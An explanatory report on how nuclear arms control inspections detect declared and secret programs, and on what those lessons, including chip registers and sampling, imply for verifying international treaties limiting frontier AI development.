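# Lessons from nuclear arms control verification for detecting covert AI programs

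## How inspectors check declared nuclear sites and search for secret ones

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would have states agree to halt or cap the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The parties would need to verify such an agreement by gathering and judging evidence on whether each of them keeps it. The hardest case is a covert AI program, in which a state signs the agreement and then carries on in secret. The other parties would need to find that program before it produced the kind of system the agreement forbids. No international AI inspectorate exists yet, so the best evidence on whether they could do so comes from nuclear arms control, where inspectors have faced a similar problem for over fifty years. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) uses that record to argue that states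 could verify AI treaties too, with enough preparation.

The closest parallel is the system around the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their nuclear weapons. All the others promise never to acquire any and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna. Its checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons are called safeguards.

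### Why inspectors follow uranium and plutonium

A nuclear bomb needs a design, conventional explosives and precise electronics, and a capable state can produce these in fairly ordinary workshops. It also needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is by far the hardest part to get. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element) that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb.

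An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Most plants today use centrifuges, tall tubes that spin very fast. Operators feed in uranium as a gas, and the spin drives the slightly heavier uranium-238 towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle a little richer in uranium-235. Each pass raises the share very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of centrifuges in a chain. Nuclear power uses uranium enriched to about 5% and weapons about 90%, according to Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities*. The same centrifuges can produce either. The IAEA classifies uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched.

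In a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant then separates chemically from the spent fuel.

Both routes to a nuclear weapon require a few recognizable kinds of plant and a material that outsiders can weigh. Inspectors who can account for every kilogram of it don't have to judge what a government intends.

### Checks at declared sites

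Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard agreement that the NPT requires, a state first reports to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where, then keeps the figures up to date. The sites it reports are called declared facilities, and any that it should have reported but hasn't are undeclared. Full accounting begins once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so it doesn't cover mines and ore mills.

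Each plant then keeps a material account, much as a shop keeps a stock account. Over a period of roughly a year, the operator works out:

opening stock + receipts and production − shipments and other removals − closing stock = material unaccounted for

When nuclear material comes as separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, people can count them, and the amount unaccounted for should be zero. When it flows as gas, liquid or powder, that amount is rarely exactly zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks in pipes and filters. This is a real weakness, because in a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb.

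Inspectors compare the state's account with the plant's records and then with the material itself. They can't measure everything, so they pick items at random. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each, and the state has secretly replaced the contents of eight. If inspectors measure 50 cans, each fake has a 75% chance of not being picked. The chance that they miss all eight is about 0.75 to the eighth power, or 10%, so measuring a quarter of the store gives about a 90% chance of detecting the theft. A more careful state could take the same 8 kg by removing 40 g from every can. Measuring any can would then reveal the theft, but only with an instrument precise enough to tell 960 g from 1,000 g. Inspectors therefore combine many quick checks with a few very precise ones, and send some samples to a laboratory.

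Seals and cameras monitor sites between visits. Breaking a seal leaves a trace, and inspectors who find a broken one must measure again whatever was behind it. Cameras record who moves what. At some enrichment plants, online monitors also track the level of enrichment while inspectors are away. These devices help against one concealment method in the IAEA's safeguards glossary, which is to borrow material from another plant during an inspection to replace stolen material. The glossary also lists dummy fuel assemblies, false records, tampering with cameras and obstructing inspectors.

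Finally, inspectors check the building. A state must send preliminary information as soon as it decides to construct a nuclear plant, and more detail as the design advances. The IAEA uses the plans to choose its measuring points and list the plant's essential equipment. Inspectors then visit to see whether the plant matches the drawings, since an extra pipe could carry material around a measuring point. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, urges designers to allow for safeguards from the start, because refitting a finished plant can be costly.

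The IAEA judges how much checking is enough using the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. This amount allows for losses in manufacturing. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon, and the standard intervals between inspections broadly follow those times.

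| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Inspection interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | one month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds and mixtures | as above | 1–3 weeks | one month |
| The same, inside spent fuel | as above | 1–3 months | three months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | twelve months |

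Inspectors aim for about a 90% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity of the most sensitive material, but they accept lower odds elsewhere. In one IAEA example, a check on fresh reactor fuel has a 50% chance of detecting an item that is missing or plainly fake.

The inspection intervals are a compromise. A state that already held highly enriched metal could in principle shape it into weapon parts in under two weeks and finish before the next monthly visit. But the estimates assume the worst case, in which the state has already built and tested its workshops and finished every other component of the bomb. They also leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device. The IAEA holds states to the schedule. In July 2025, it reminded Iran of the one-month goal and told it that a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue (IAEA, 2025).

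Since the early 2000s the Agency has also tailored its effort to each country. Analysts map every plausible route a state could take to obtain one significant quantity and estimate how long each would take. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) sorts these routes into near term (two years or less), medium term and long term (five years or more). Inspectors focus most on short routes that involve sensitive material. However, many routes include a step at an undeclared plant.

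### The search for undeclared sites

Inspectors can account for all the nuclear material a state has declared and still miss an undeclared plant. A comprehensive safeguards agreement applies to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not, but routine inspections are limited to agreed points inside declared facilities. To look elsewhere, the IAEA has to ask for a "special inspection", which it has very rarely tried to do. A special inspection requires either the state's consent or a confrontation in the Agency's 35-state Board of Governors.

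The discovery in 1991 of Iraq's large secret program, which had grown up alongside inspected sites, pushed states to widen these powers. In 1997 the Board approved the model for the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state chooses whether to adopt. A state that does so reports much more, including:

- its uranium mines;
- research on enrichment and reprocessing, even where no nuclear material is involved;
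- the manufacture of key equipment such as centrifuge parts, and exports of it;
- every building on a nuclear site, whatever its use.

It also grants "complementary access", the right to visit places beyond the routine inspection points.

A search usually begins with a lead. The IAEA has no spies, but as Baker explains, it receives voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and analyzes the limited information it has. Trade data can show that a country has bought equipment that its declared plants don't need. Commercial satellite images can show a new building with unusual power lines or security. Analysts also read scientific papers and news reports. The extra declarations help because they give inspectors more claims to check against the other evidence.

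The IAEA then normally asks the state to explain the discrepancy. If the answer doesn't satisfy the agency, inspectors can ask to visit. Under the Additional Protocol they generally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site where they are already working. The state may hide commercial or military secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. The protocol does not let inspectors go wherever they want. They may ask to take environmental samples at a location the state has not declared. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means, for example at a neighboring site.

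Environmental samples are often the most revealing part of a visit. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Work with these materials sheds dust that is very hard to clean away completely, and the mix of isotopes in a single particle can show how enriched the uranium is. A few wipes can thus contradict a state's account of what it did in a building, even after it has moved the equipment out.

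The IAEA cannot force entry to a site or punish anyone. The Director General reports to the Board, which can find a state in breach of its agreement and refer the matter to the UN Security Council. The Council can then impose sanctions. Some reports go to both bodies at the same time, as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2026/8)* (2026) did.

If a state has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and the IAEA has found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Reaching this conclusion takes years. By June 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA had reached it for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements. In mid-2025, 47 of the 191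 states with safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol in force, so the IAEA could not draw the conclusion for them. The broader conclusion is not proof, and the IAEA promises only "credible" rather than absolute assurance.

### Missile treaties and test bans

Missile treaties are verified by remote monitoring and on-site inspections, while test bans depend on sensor networks. The US-Soviet agreements of 1972 relied only on national technical means, a state's own remote monitoring tools such as satellites and radar, which was workable because missile silos are large and hard to move. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a whole class of missiles, added inspections on the ground. For thirteen years, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left the gate. Glaser (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification*,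 counts about 850 inspections under that treaty and more than 1,100 under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. Short-notice visits were subject to quotas. New START, the most recent of these treaties, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. It expired in 2026, and Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, note that nothing has replaced it. For test bans, a network of some 300 stations detects the waves that an explosion sends through the ground, sea and air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. It operates even though the 1996 treaty behind it has never come into force. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 33 arms control treaties and found that the parties to two-sided treaties nearly always inspect each other, while treaties with many members use an international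 body about half the time.

### The size of the inspectorate

The IAEA's safeguards system is small for one that covers most of the world. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The visits cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. In the early 2020s the IAEA reported about 870 safeguards staff, of whom only about 275 were inspectors who regularly went into the field.

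Most inspection work takes place at sites that states have declared. In 2018, 183 of 3,011 field verifications, or about 6%, were complementary accesses, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Monitoring from a distance has grown since then. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, up from the 1,768 it reported for 2023, while the number of field verifications fell slightly.

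The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, or 39% of the Agency's regular operating budget. That averages about €130,000 for each of 1,300 sites, including the cost of the laboratories and the analysts in Vienna. Member states kept the regular budget at its 2025 level without adjusting for inflation, although the amount of nuclear material under safeguards keeps rising.

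## Baker's argument that AI treaties could be verified as nuclear treaties were

Baker did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, though he notes that his views are not necessarily the company's. His report is narrower than its title and considers only rules on training AI models with thousands of AI chips, the specialized data-center processors that developers use to train and run large models. He argues that, with certain preparations, the main foreseeable difficulties of checking compliance with such rules would be ones that were "manageable" in nuclear arms control. By this he means that some nuclear verification system faced a similar or greater difficulty, yet states adopted the system and it worked.

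Baker chose chips because the other ingredients of AI, algorithms and data, are harder to track. He assumes that each chip would carry a built-in mechanism to help inspectors, such as a log of its activity that reveals any tampering. Inspectors would check that the mechanism was present and intact, then use it to find out what the chip had done. The rules could vary. In one of his examples, developers must stop training a model once it reaches a set score on a benchmark of cyberattack skill.

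Baker bases his claim that the nuclear systems worked on his reading of their detection record, in which the strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure. His definition also considers each difficulty separately. But an AI treaty might combine the secrecy of missile bases with the many sites and private owners of civilian nuclear power, and no nuclear system has had to handle both at once.

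### Secrecy, cost and legal authority

Baker studied the history of nuclear negotiations to see why states had resisted inspection, and judged that secrecy, cost and a lack of legal authority would cause the most trouble for verifying AI treaties.

The owners of AI chips would fear spies and saboteurs. They would have to reveal where their data centers are, but nearly all states have told the IAEA where their civilian nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear missiles. Inspectors would also have to come close to valuable secrets. In New START inspections, the host opened the front end of a missile but laid a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. States have also accepted IAEA cameras and inspectors near sensitive centrifuges, with escorts and other precautions. These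 arrangements were hard to reach, and in the early 1970s Soviet negotiators rejected inspections altogether for fear of espionage.

These precedents are more useful for verifying whether and where chips are present than how they are used. Nuclear inspectors can count warheads under a cover and learn almost nothing else, but checking what a chip computed means asking about the developer's most valuable property: its code, data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Baker leaves open whether AI inspectors could do their job while learning as little as nuclear inspectors do.

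On cost, he makes three rough comparisons with the IAEA:

- **Visits.** The IAEA made about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates of the number of large data centers ranged from 100 to 1,000, and only some of those held advanced AI chips.
- **Items examined.** IAEA inspectors examined perhaps 140,000 items a year, as well as 25,000 seals. AI inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year, even if the world had far more chips than it did in 2023.
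- **Lost work.** Inspections interrupt nuclear power plants at a cost of about 0.002% of gross world product. For AI chips the figure would be about 0.006%, on the extreme assumption that chips produced everything in the world economy.

Baker counts anything less than ten times the IAEA's burden as roughly similar, which is generous. He also assumes that inspectors could check chip factories without interrupting production, and says that costs could be much higher if they can't. He gives no figure for the cost of building the mechanism into chips or of any slowdown it causes, saying only that research and narrow rules could in theory reduce that cost enough.

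No inspectorate has the legal authority to enter data centers to check an AI treaty. Baker cites the gradual growth of nuclear verification as a precedent. IAEA safeguards began with research reactors, spread during the 1960s to every kind of declared facility, and reached undeclared sites only in the 1990s. The US-Soviet missile treaties relied at first on satellites alone and later added inspections. According to an IAEA history that Baker quotes, governments would once have regarded short-notice inspections as an inadmissible breach of sovereignty. Changes that the IAEA's members could make by majority vote, such as new inspection equipment, came fairly quickly, but those that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer and still do not apply everywhere.

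The nuclear precedent is less reassuring for a fast-moving technology like AI, because the IAEA took about thirty years to expand its inspections from research reactors to undeclared sites. States agreed to inspections of undeclared sites only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program.

From this history Baker derives two preparations, which he calls "tall orders":

- develop ways of checking chips that protect private data, resist tampering and cost an acceptable amount;
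- set up an early, incomplete verification system, with powers flexible enough for states to extend it quickly once they want to.

### A register of every chip

Baker sketches a system of chip accounting. States would keep a register of where every advanced AI chip is, and inspectors would check it, as the IAEA does for uranium and plutonium. He offers the sketch to show that inspectors could track the hardware using methods with nuclear precedents, not as a policy proposal.

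Under the treaty Baker imagines, every chip has a unique identifier. States tell an international organization the location and type of each chip and each chipmaking machine. Data-center-quality chips are allowed only in factories, data centers, stores and disposal sites, or briefly in transit between them. Baker then considers how a state could cheat.

| Place | How a state might cheat | How inspectors might find out |
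|---|---|---|
| Declared chip factory | Make more chips than it reports, or run an unreported machine | Meters on the machines, purchases of materials, monitored exits |
| Secret chip factory | Make chips where nobody is checking | Satellite images, suppliers' sales, visits to suspect sites |
| Transport | Divert a shipment | Cameras and GPS on vehicles, checks after arrival |
| Declared data center or store | Remove listed chips or hide unlisted ones | Random checks of identifiers, counts, building plans, cameras |
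| Disposal site | Report chips as destroyed and keep them | Inspectors watching the destruction, or a wait until the chips are obsolete |
| Secret data center | Run chips that should be elsewhere | Satellite images, purchases of data-center equipment, visits to suspect sites |

Several of these methods are taken from nuclear verification with little change. American inspectors monitored a factory's exits at Votkinsk, for example. For the random checks, inspectors would pick identifiers from the register and ask the operator to take them to those chips. An operator might claim that a missing chip had just left for another site, so each site would have to hold chips for a minimum time before shipping them on. During a visit, some inspectors would watch the doors in case staff moved chips between rooms ahead of the other inspectors.

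Baker counts at least five layers of defense against the use of many chips at undeclared sites. At least two methods cover each way of getting chips to those sites, at least two more cover each way of storing and using them there, and the fifth layer is information from people, such as tips and interviews. He counts three layers against tampering with chips at declared sites.

The number of layers probably overstates the protection. Satellite images, purchase records and visits to suspect sites are each used in more than one layer, so a state that learned to evade one of them would weaken several layers at once. Baker judges that some layers would catch each kind of cheating at least 90% of the time, but this judgment rests on an analogy with nuclear verification, since nobody has tried the scheme. The scheme would also work best for chips that inspectors have tracked from the factory, and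 many chips left the factory before any register existed.

### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Inspectors could not examine every chip, so they would take a random sample, as they do with cans of plutonium. Suppose that M of the N chips on the register are missing or altered. A chip picked at random then has a chance of 1 − M/N of being in order. If inspectors make n independent checks, the chance that they miss every bad chip is (1 − M/N) to the nth power. They want this to be no more than 1 − p, where p is the chance of detection they are aiming for. Solving for n, and repeating the exercise F times a year, gives Baker's formula:

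checks per year = F × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

- **N** is the number of chips on the register.
- **M** is the number of chips a state would need for a serious violation.
- **p** is the desired chance of detection.
- **F** is the number of rounds of checking per year.
- **ln** is the natural logarithm.

Baker considers a case with 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed when he wrote, in which a violation requires 10,000 of them. Inspectors do one round of checks a year and want a 90% chance of detecting the violation in that round. The share of chips used in the violation, M/N, is 0.000004, so the formula gives about 580,000 checks.

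The real number of chips is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. If each unit is one chip, M/N is 0.0005 and inspectors need about 4,600 checks, or roughly one chip in 4,300. If the stock tripled in 2026, as it did in 2025, they would need about 14,000 checks, still fewer than the number of seals the IAEA verifies in a year. These results are approximate because inspectors would check individual chips, which differ in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, for instance, counts one Google TPUv7 chip as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

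The result depends just as heavily on M. With 20 million chips on the register, inspectors would need about 460 checks to detect a violation that used 100,000 chips, and about 46,000 to detect one that used 1,000. Baker expects better algorithms to reduce the computing power that dangerous training requires, so a treaty would have to lower M over time and inspectors would have to check more chips.

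Sampling a register cannot find chips that were never on it. If a state secretly made or smuggled 10,000 chips, or did not declare them when the register began, inspectors would still find every chip they sampled in its proper place. The 90% figure therefore applies only to chips that a state has declared and then removed or altered. To find undeclared chips, inspectors would depend on satellites, purchase records, visits and informants.

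### What inspectors could measure

Even a chip in its proper place could be running a forbidden training job. Nuclear inspectors can settle many questions by measurement. The INF Treaty, for example, banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) object that AI has no equivalent. They write that nuclear checks rest on physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards, and that no such method can show in advance that an AI system will do harm. Some researchers try to explain the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz do not think this work yet yields evidence that all experts would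 accept.

One reply is that chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them, read their identifiers and measure the electricity they use. That is enough to verify a rule that chips must stay at declared sites, or that no site may hold more than a certain number, but not a rule about what a model can do, such as Baker's own example of a limit on skill at cyberattacks. He accepts that nuclear inspectors have never had to detect a violation from limited access to code, computer hardware or models. The objection is therefore strong when inspectors have to judge a declared training run, but weaker when they are searching for a covert AI program at a hidden site, where they mainly have to find the chips.

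That search would still lack environmental sampling, one of the IAEA's best tools. Baker sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the stray uranium particles it detects. He also points out that states negotiated nuclear inspections after clear demonstrations of the danger, while some AI risks were still speculative when he wrote. This matters for his definition of "manageable", because states accept costly and intrusive inspections partly out of fear. He expected them to accept less cost and intrusion for AI, though he thought that might change as the risks became more pressing.

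AI looks easier to verify in another respect. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, whereas uranium mines and nuclear plants are spread across many countries, so inspectors would have fewer places to watch at the start of the supply chain.

### How later work revised the argument

Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and three colleagues, 2025) drew on 18 expert interviews and split verification into parts. Inspectors must confirm that declared uses of chips are what the owner says they are and that they follow the rules. They must also rule out undeclared uses, both in known data centers and in hidden ones. A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever part is easiest to evade, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part.

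The paper describes six layers, each of which could in principle cover every part of the task:

- **Security features in chips** would record what each chip had run.
- **Network taps** would copy a sample of the data that passes between chips, for comparison with what the owner had declared.
- **Sensors** would measure power use and other physical signs of undeclared work, while separate trusted computers re-ran pieces of the declared work.
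- **Whistleblower programs** would let employees report violations safely.
- **Interviews** might expose a violation through inconsistent answers.
- **National intelligence agencies** would look for evidence on their own.

The 2023 argument relied on a mechanism inside the chip, which is now only one of six verification layers. Security researchers have repeatedly broken leading companies' hardware protections, and owners usually cannot repair hardware flaws in finished chips. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-center chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion. Owners could add some taps and sensors to the chips they already have.

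Baker and colleagues also give a smaller role to the methods closest to nuclear inspection. They list satellite images, cameras, checks of building plans and inspections for hidden chips only as supplements, because they judged these methods either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. In 2023 the same methods had made up much of the five-layer defense. Tracing chips from manufacture to destruction remains a main defense against hidden data centers, but Baker and colleagues concede that existing chips "would be a challenge". The technical alternative is to build chips or servers that block forbidden work, but this would not address older hardware that a state has already hidden.

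The authors expect states to be able to evade the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. So the first preparation Baker asked for in 2023 was still unfinished in 2025. The layers that rely on people need much less preparation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and any large secret project would involve many people who might talk. But a state could use a small, loyal and closely watched team, and the team could shrink further as AI takes over engineering work.

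Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, approached the problem from the nuclear side. She reviewed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear program and asked whether each could have a counterpart for AI. She considered how hard it would be to build, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start. Three of her examples show the range:

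- **High feasibility: a database of public information.** The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and other material twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
- **Medium feasibility: voluntary reporting.** AI companies already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks. They could add reports of misuse and test results, but only if they chose to.
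- **Low feasibility: hardware inventories.** Data centers would send a confidential list of their chips and other equipment to a central body, which would need the power to demand it. No such body exists.

The ratings measure how easily people could introduce each tool now, not how well it would detect cheating. Krawec gives the lowest of the three ratings to the tool closest to Baker's chip register. A public database and voluntary reports could be part of the early, incomplete system he recommends, and might produce leads to a hidden data center. Neither would give inspectors the right to visit it, so states would still have to negotiate that right separately.

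## How the secret nuclear programs of Iraq, North Korea and Iran came to light

Seven states have pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT, according to a Harvard count that Baker uses: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. As far as anyone knows, none of them took a significant quantity of material from a site under inspection. The serious cheating happened in places inspectors did not visit, or before they arrived.

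### Iraq

Iraq's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. Inspectors came about twice a year to Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad, to check the fuel for its declared reactors. During the 1980s, Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings there, which routine inspections did not cover, and Iraq later built larger plants elsewhere. The main method used powerful magnets to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms so that the lighter uranium-235 landed in a separate collector. The United States had enriched uranium this way in the Second World War but dropped the method as wasteful, and few foreign analysts expected anyone to revive it.

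Iraq's secret nuclear program ran for about ten years before the IAEA learned of it. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons work and gave inspectors far wider rights than they had anywhere else. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying parts of uranium enrichment machines away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment work in early July, and inspectors spent the next few years dismantling the program.

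Declared material was also at risk. Baker notes that after invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor for a bomb. It dropped the plan only because coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single batch in 1990. Inspectors took samples at Yongbyon, its main nuclear center, and laboratories tested them for americium. Separation removes americium from plutonium, but more builds up steadily as one plutonium isotope decays, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several batches over about three years. North Korea had clearly made more plutonium than it declared, but inspectors could not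 tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

The United States then showed the IAEA satellite images of two sites at Yongbyon that seemed to hold undeclared waste from the earlier work. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, announced in March that it would leave the NPT, and suspended that decision in June. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, it froze its reactor and reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

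The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of working secretly on enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. Outside researchers did not publicly identify a second suspected enrichment plant, at Kangson near Pyongyang, until 2018.

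### Iran

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. In 2003 the IAEA found that it had been working on centrifuges in secret for about eighteen years. The discovery began in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group publicly described a site at Natanz, where Iran was building large, partly underground centrifuge halls. Inspectors first saw the site in February 2003. The rules that then applied to Iran required it to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so building Natanz was arguably not a breach, although Iran's earlier experiments with undeclared uranium were.

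A second enrichment plant, Fordow, was under construction inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, days before American, British and French leaders made it public. According to a report Baker cites, Iran disclosed the plant only after learning that Western intelligence had found it.

*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) describes two long IAEA investigations of Iran, one from 2002 to 2015 and another since 2019. Between them came the first years of the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited Iran's enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. In the second investigation, inspectors wiped surfaces at three places that Iran had never declared and found particles of processed uranium at all three, which Iran struggled to explain. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that sites it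 had been investigating had belonged to a structured secret program that lasted until the early 2000s.

In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in nearly two decades (Alvira 2026, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*). On June 12 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but that day Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants.

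The strikes also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear program. By November 2025 the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the material at the bombed sites, meaning it no longer had an unbroken record of where that material was, according to Iran Watch (2025), a website that follows Iran's weapons programs. Iran did let inspectors into facilities that the strikes had missed. WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify*, a news story from just before the next war, adds that satellite images showed activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the IAEA could not establish what it was for without access.

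The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and again hit nuclear facilities. In June, after the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). They have not gone ahead at the bombed sites, according to the IAEA's report of November 13, described in Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran refuses to discuss resuming inspections while the United States threatens to attack. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but for seventeen months they have been unable to make the standard monthly checks on 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them.

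Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan (IFEP), but nobody at the IAEA has seen it. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network there, but Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the Agency as saying that it "does not know IFEP's exact location" or whether the plant contains nuclear material.

### The role of intelligence tips

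In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria, and Western intelligence agencies later told the IAEA that it had been a nuclear reactor. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had "very likely" been one.

Iraq, North Korea and Iran are among four states where the IAEA investigated suspicious places that proved to be secret nuclear sites. According to Baker, the IAEA learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies in every case except Iraq, where inspectors were using special powers granted after a war. The Agency's routine process did not lead it to the site in any of the four states. Baker finds it convincing that American intelligence told the IAEA about Natanz before an opposition group spoke about it.

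Four cases are a small sample, and nearly all of the states involved had no Additional Protocol in force. The tally also understates the inspectors' role in North Korea. American satellites located the suspect waste sites, but the IAEA's laboratories had shown that North Korea's declaration was false. Without that result, the images would have proved much less.

This division of labor makes sense because intelligence agencies are much better equipped to find hidden sites, but their accusations are more credible once inspectors have tested them. The agencies' evidence is secret, and other governments may suspect their motives. Inspectors can also expose a state's false explanations. Iran told the IAEA that nothing had happened at one suspected location during a certain period, but commercial satellite images showed otherwise.

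Individuals can also provide tips. The United States recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, and Iran complained about the offer in a letter to the IAEA.

An AI inspectorate would probably depend on tips at least as much, because it would start with no experience and few powers. Most tips would come from the few governments with large intelligence services, chiefly the United States and China, which are also the most likely to suspect each other. Each would have to decide how much to reveal about its sources to be believed.

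### How much the track record proves

In Baker's favorable reading of this history, the strongest verification system of each kind has no known major failure. For the NPT, that system is a comprehensive safeguards agreement combined with an Additional Protocol. The failures in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria happened under a safeguards agreement alone, which negotiators had not designed to find secret plants. Even those programs came to light or were abandoned before they produced a weapon.

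Yet Baker calls Additional Protocols "nearly untested" for detecting secret weapons work. He knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while under one. The closest case is Iran, where inspectors did discover undeclared activity.

One success in one attempt says very little. If a system misses a share m of all attempts, the chance that it catches n independent attempts in a row is (1 − m) to the nth power. The highest miss rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a perfect record is:

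m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all detected | Highest miss rate still possible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A single detection is thus compatible with a system that misses up to 95% of attempts. The Iranian case was also only a partial success. If the secret program ended in the early 2000s, most of the work took place before Iran first applied the Additional Protocol, in late 2003. Inspectors found its traces more than fifteen years later, through impressive laboratory work but too late to provide the timely warning that a treaty needs.

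The test-ban network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. By the same arithmetic, that record alone is consistent with a miss rate as high as 39%. Scientists have better evidence, because the sensors also record earthquakes and mining blasts, which show how small an explosion they would pick up. The search for secret plants has no such calibration. An AI inspectorate could get some calibration by asking a cooperative state to hide chips and seeing whether inspectors find them.

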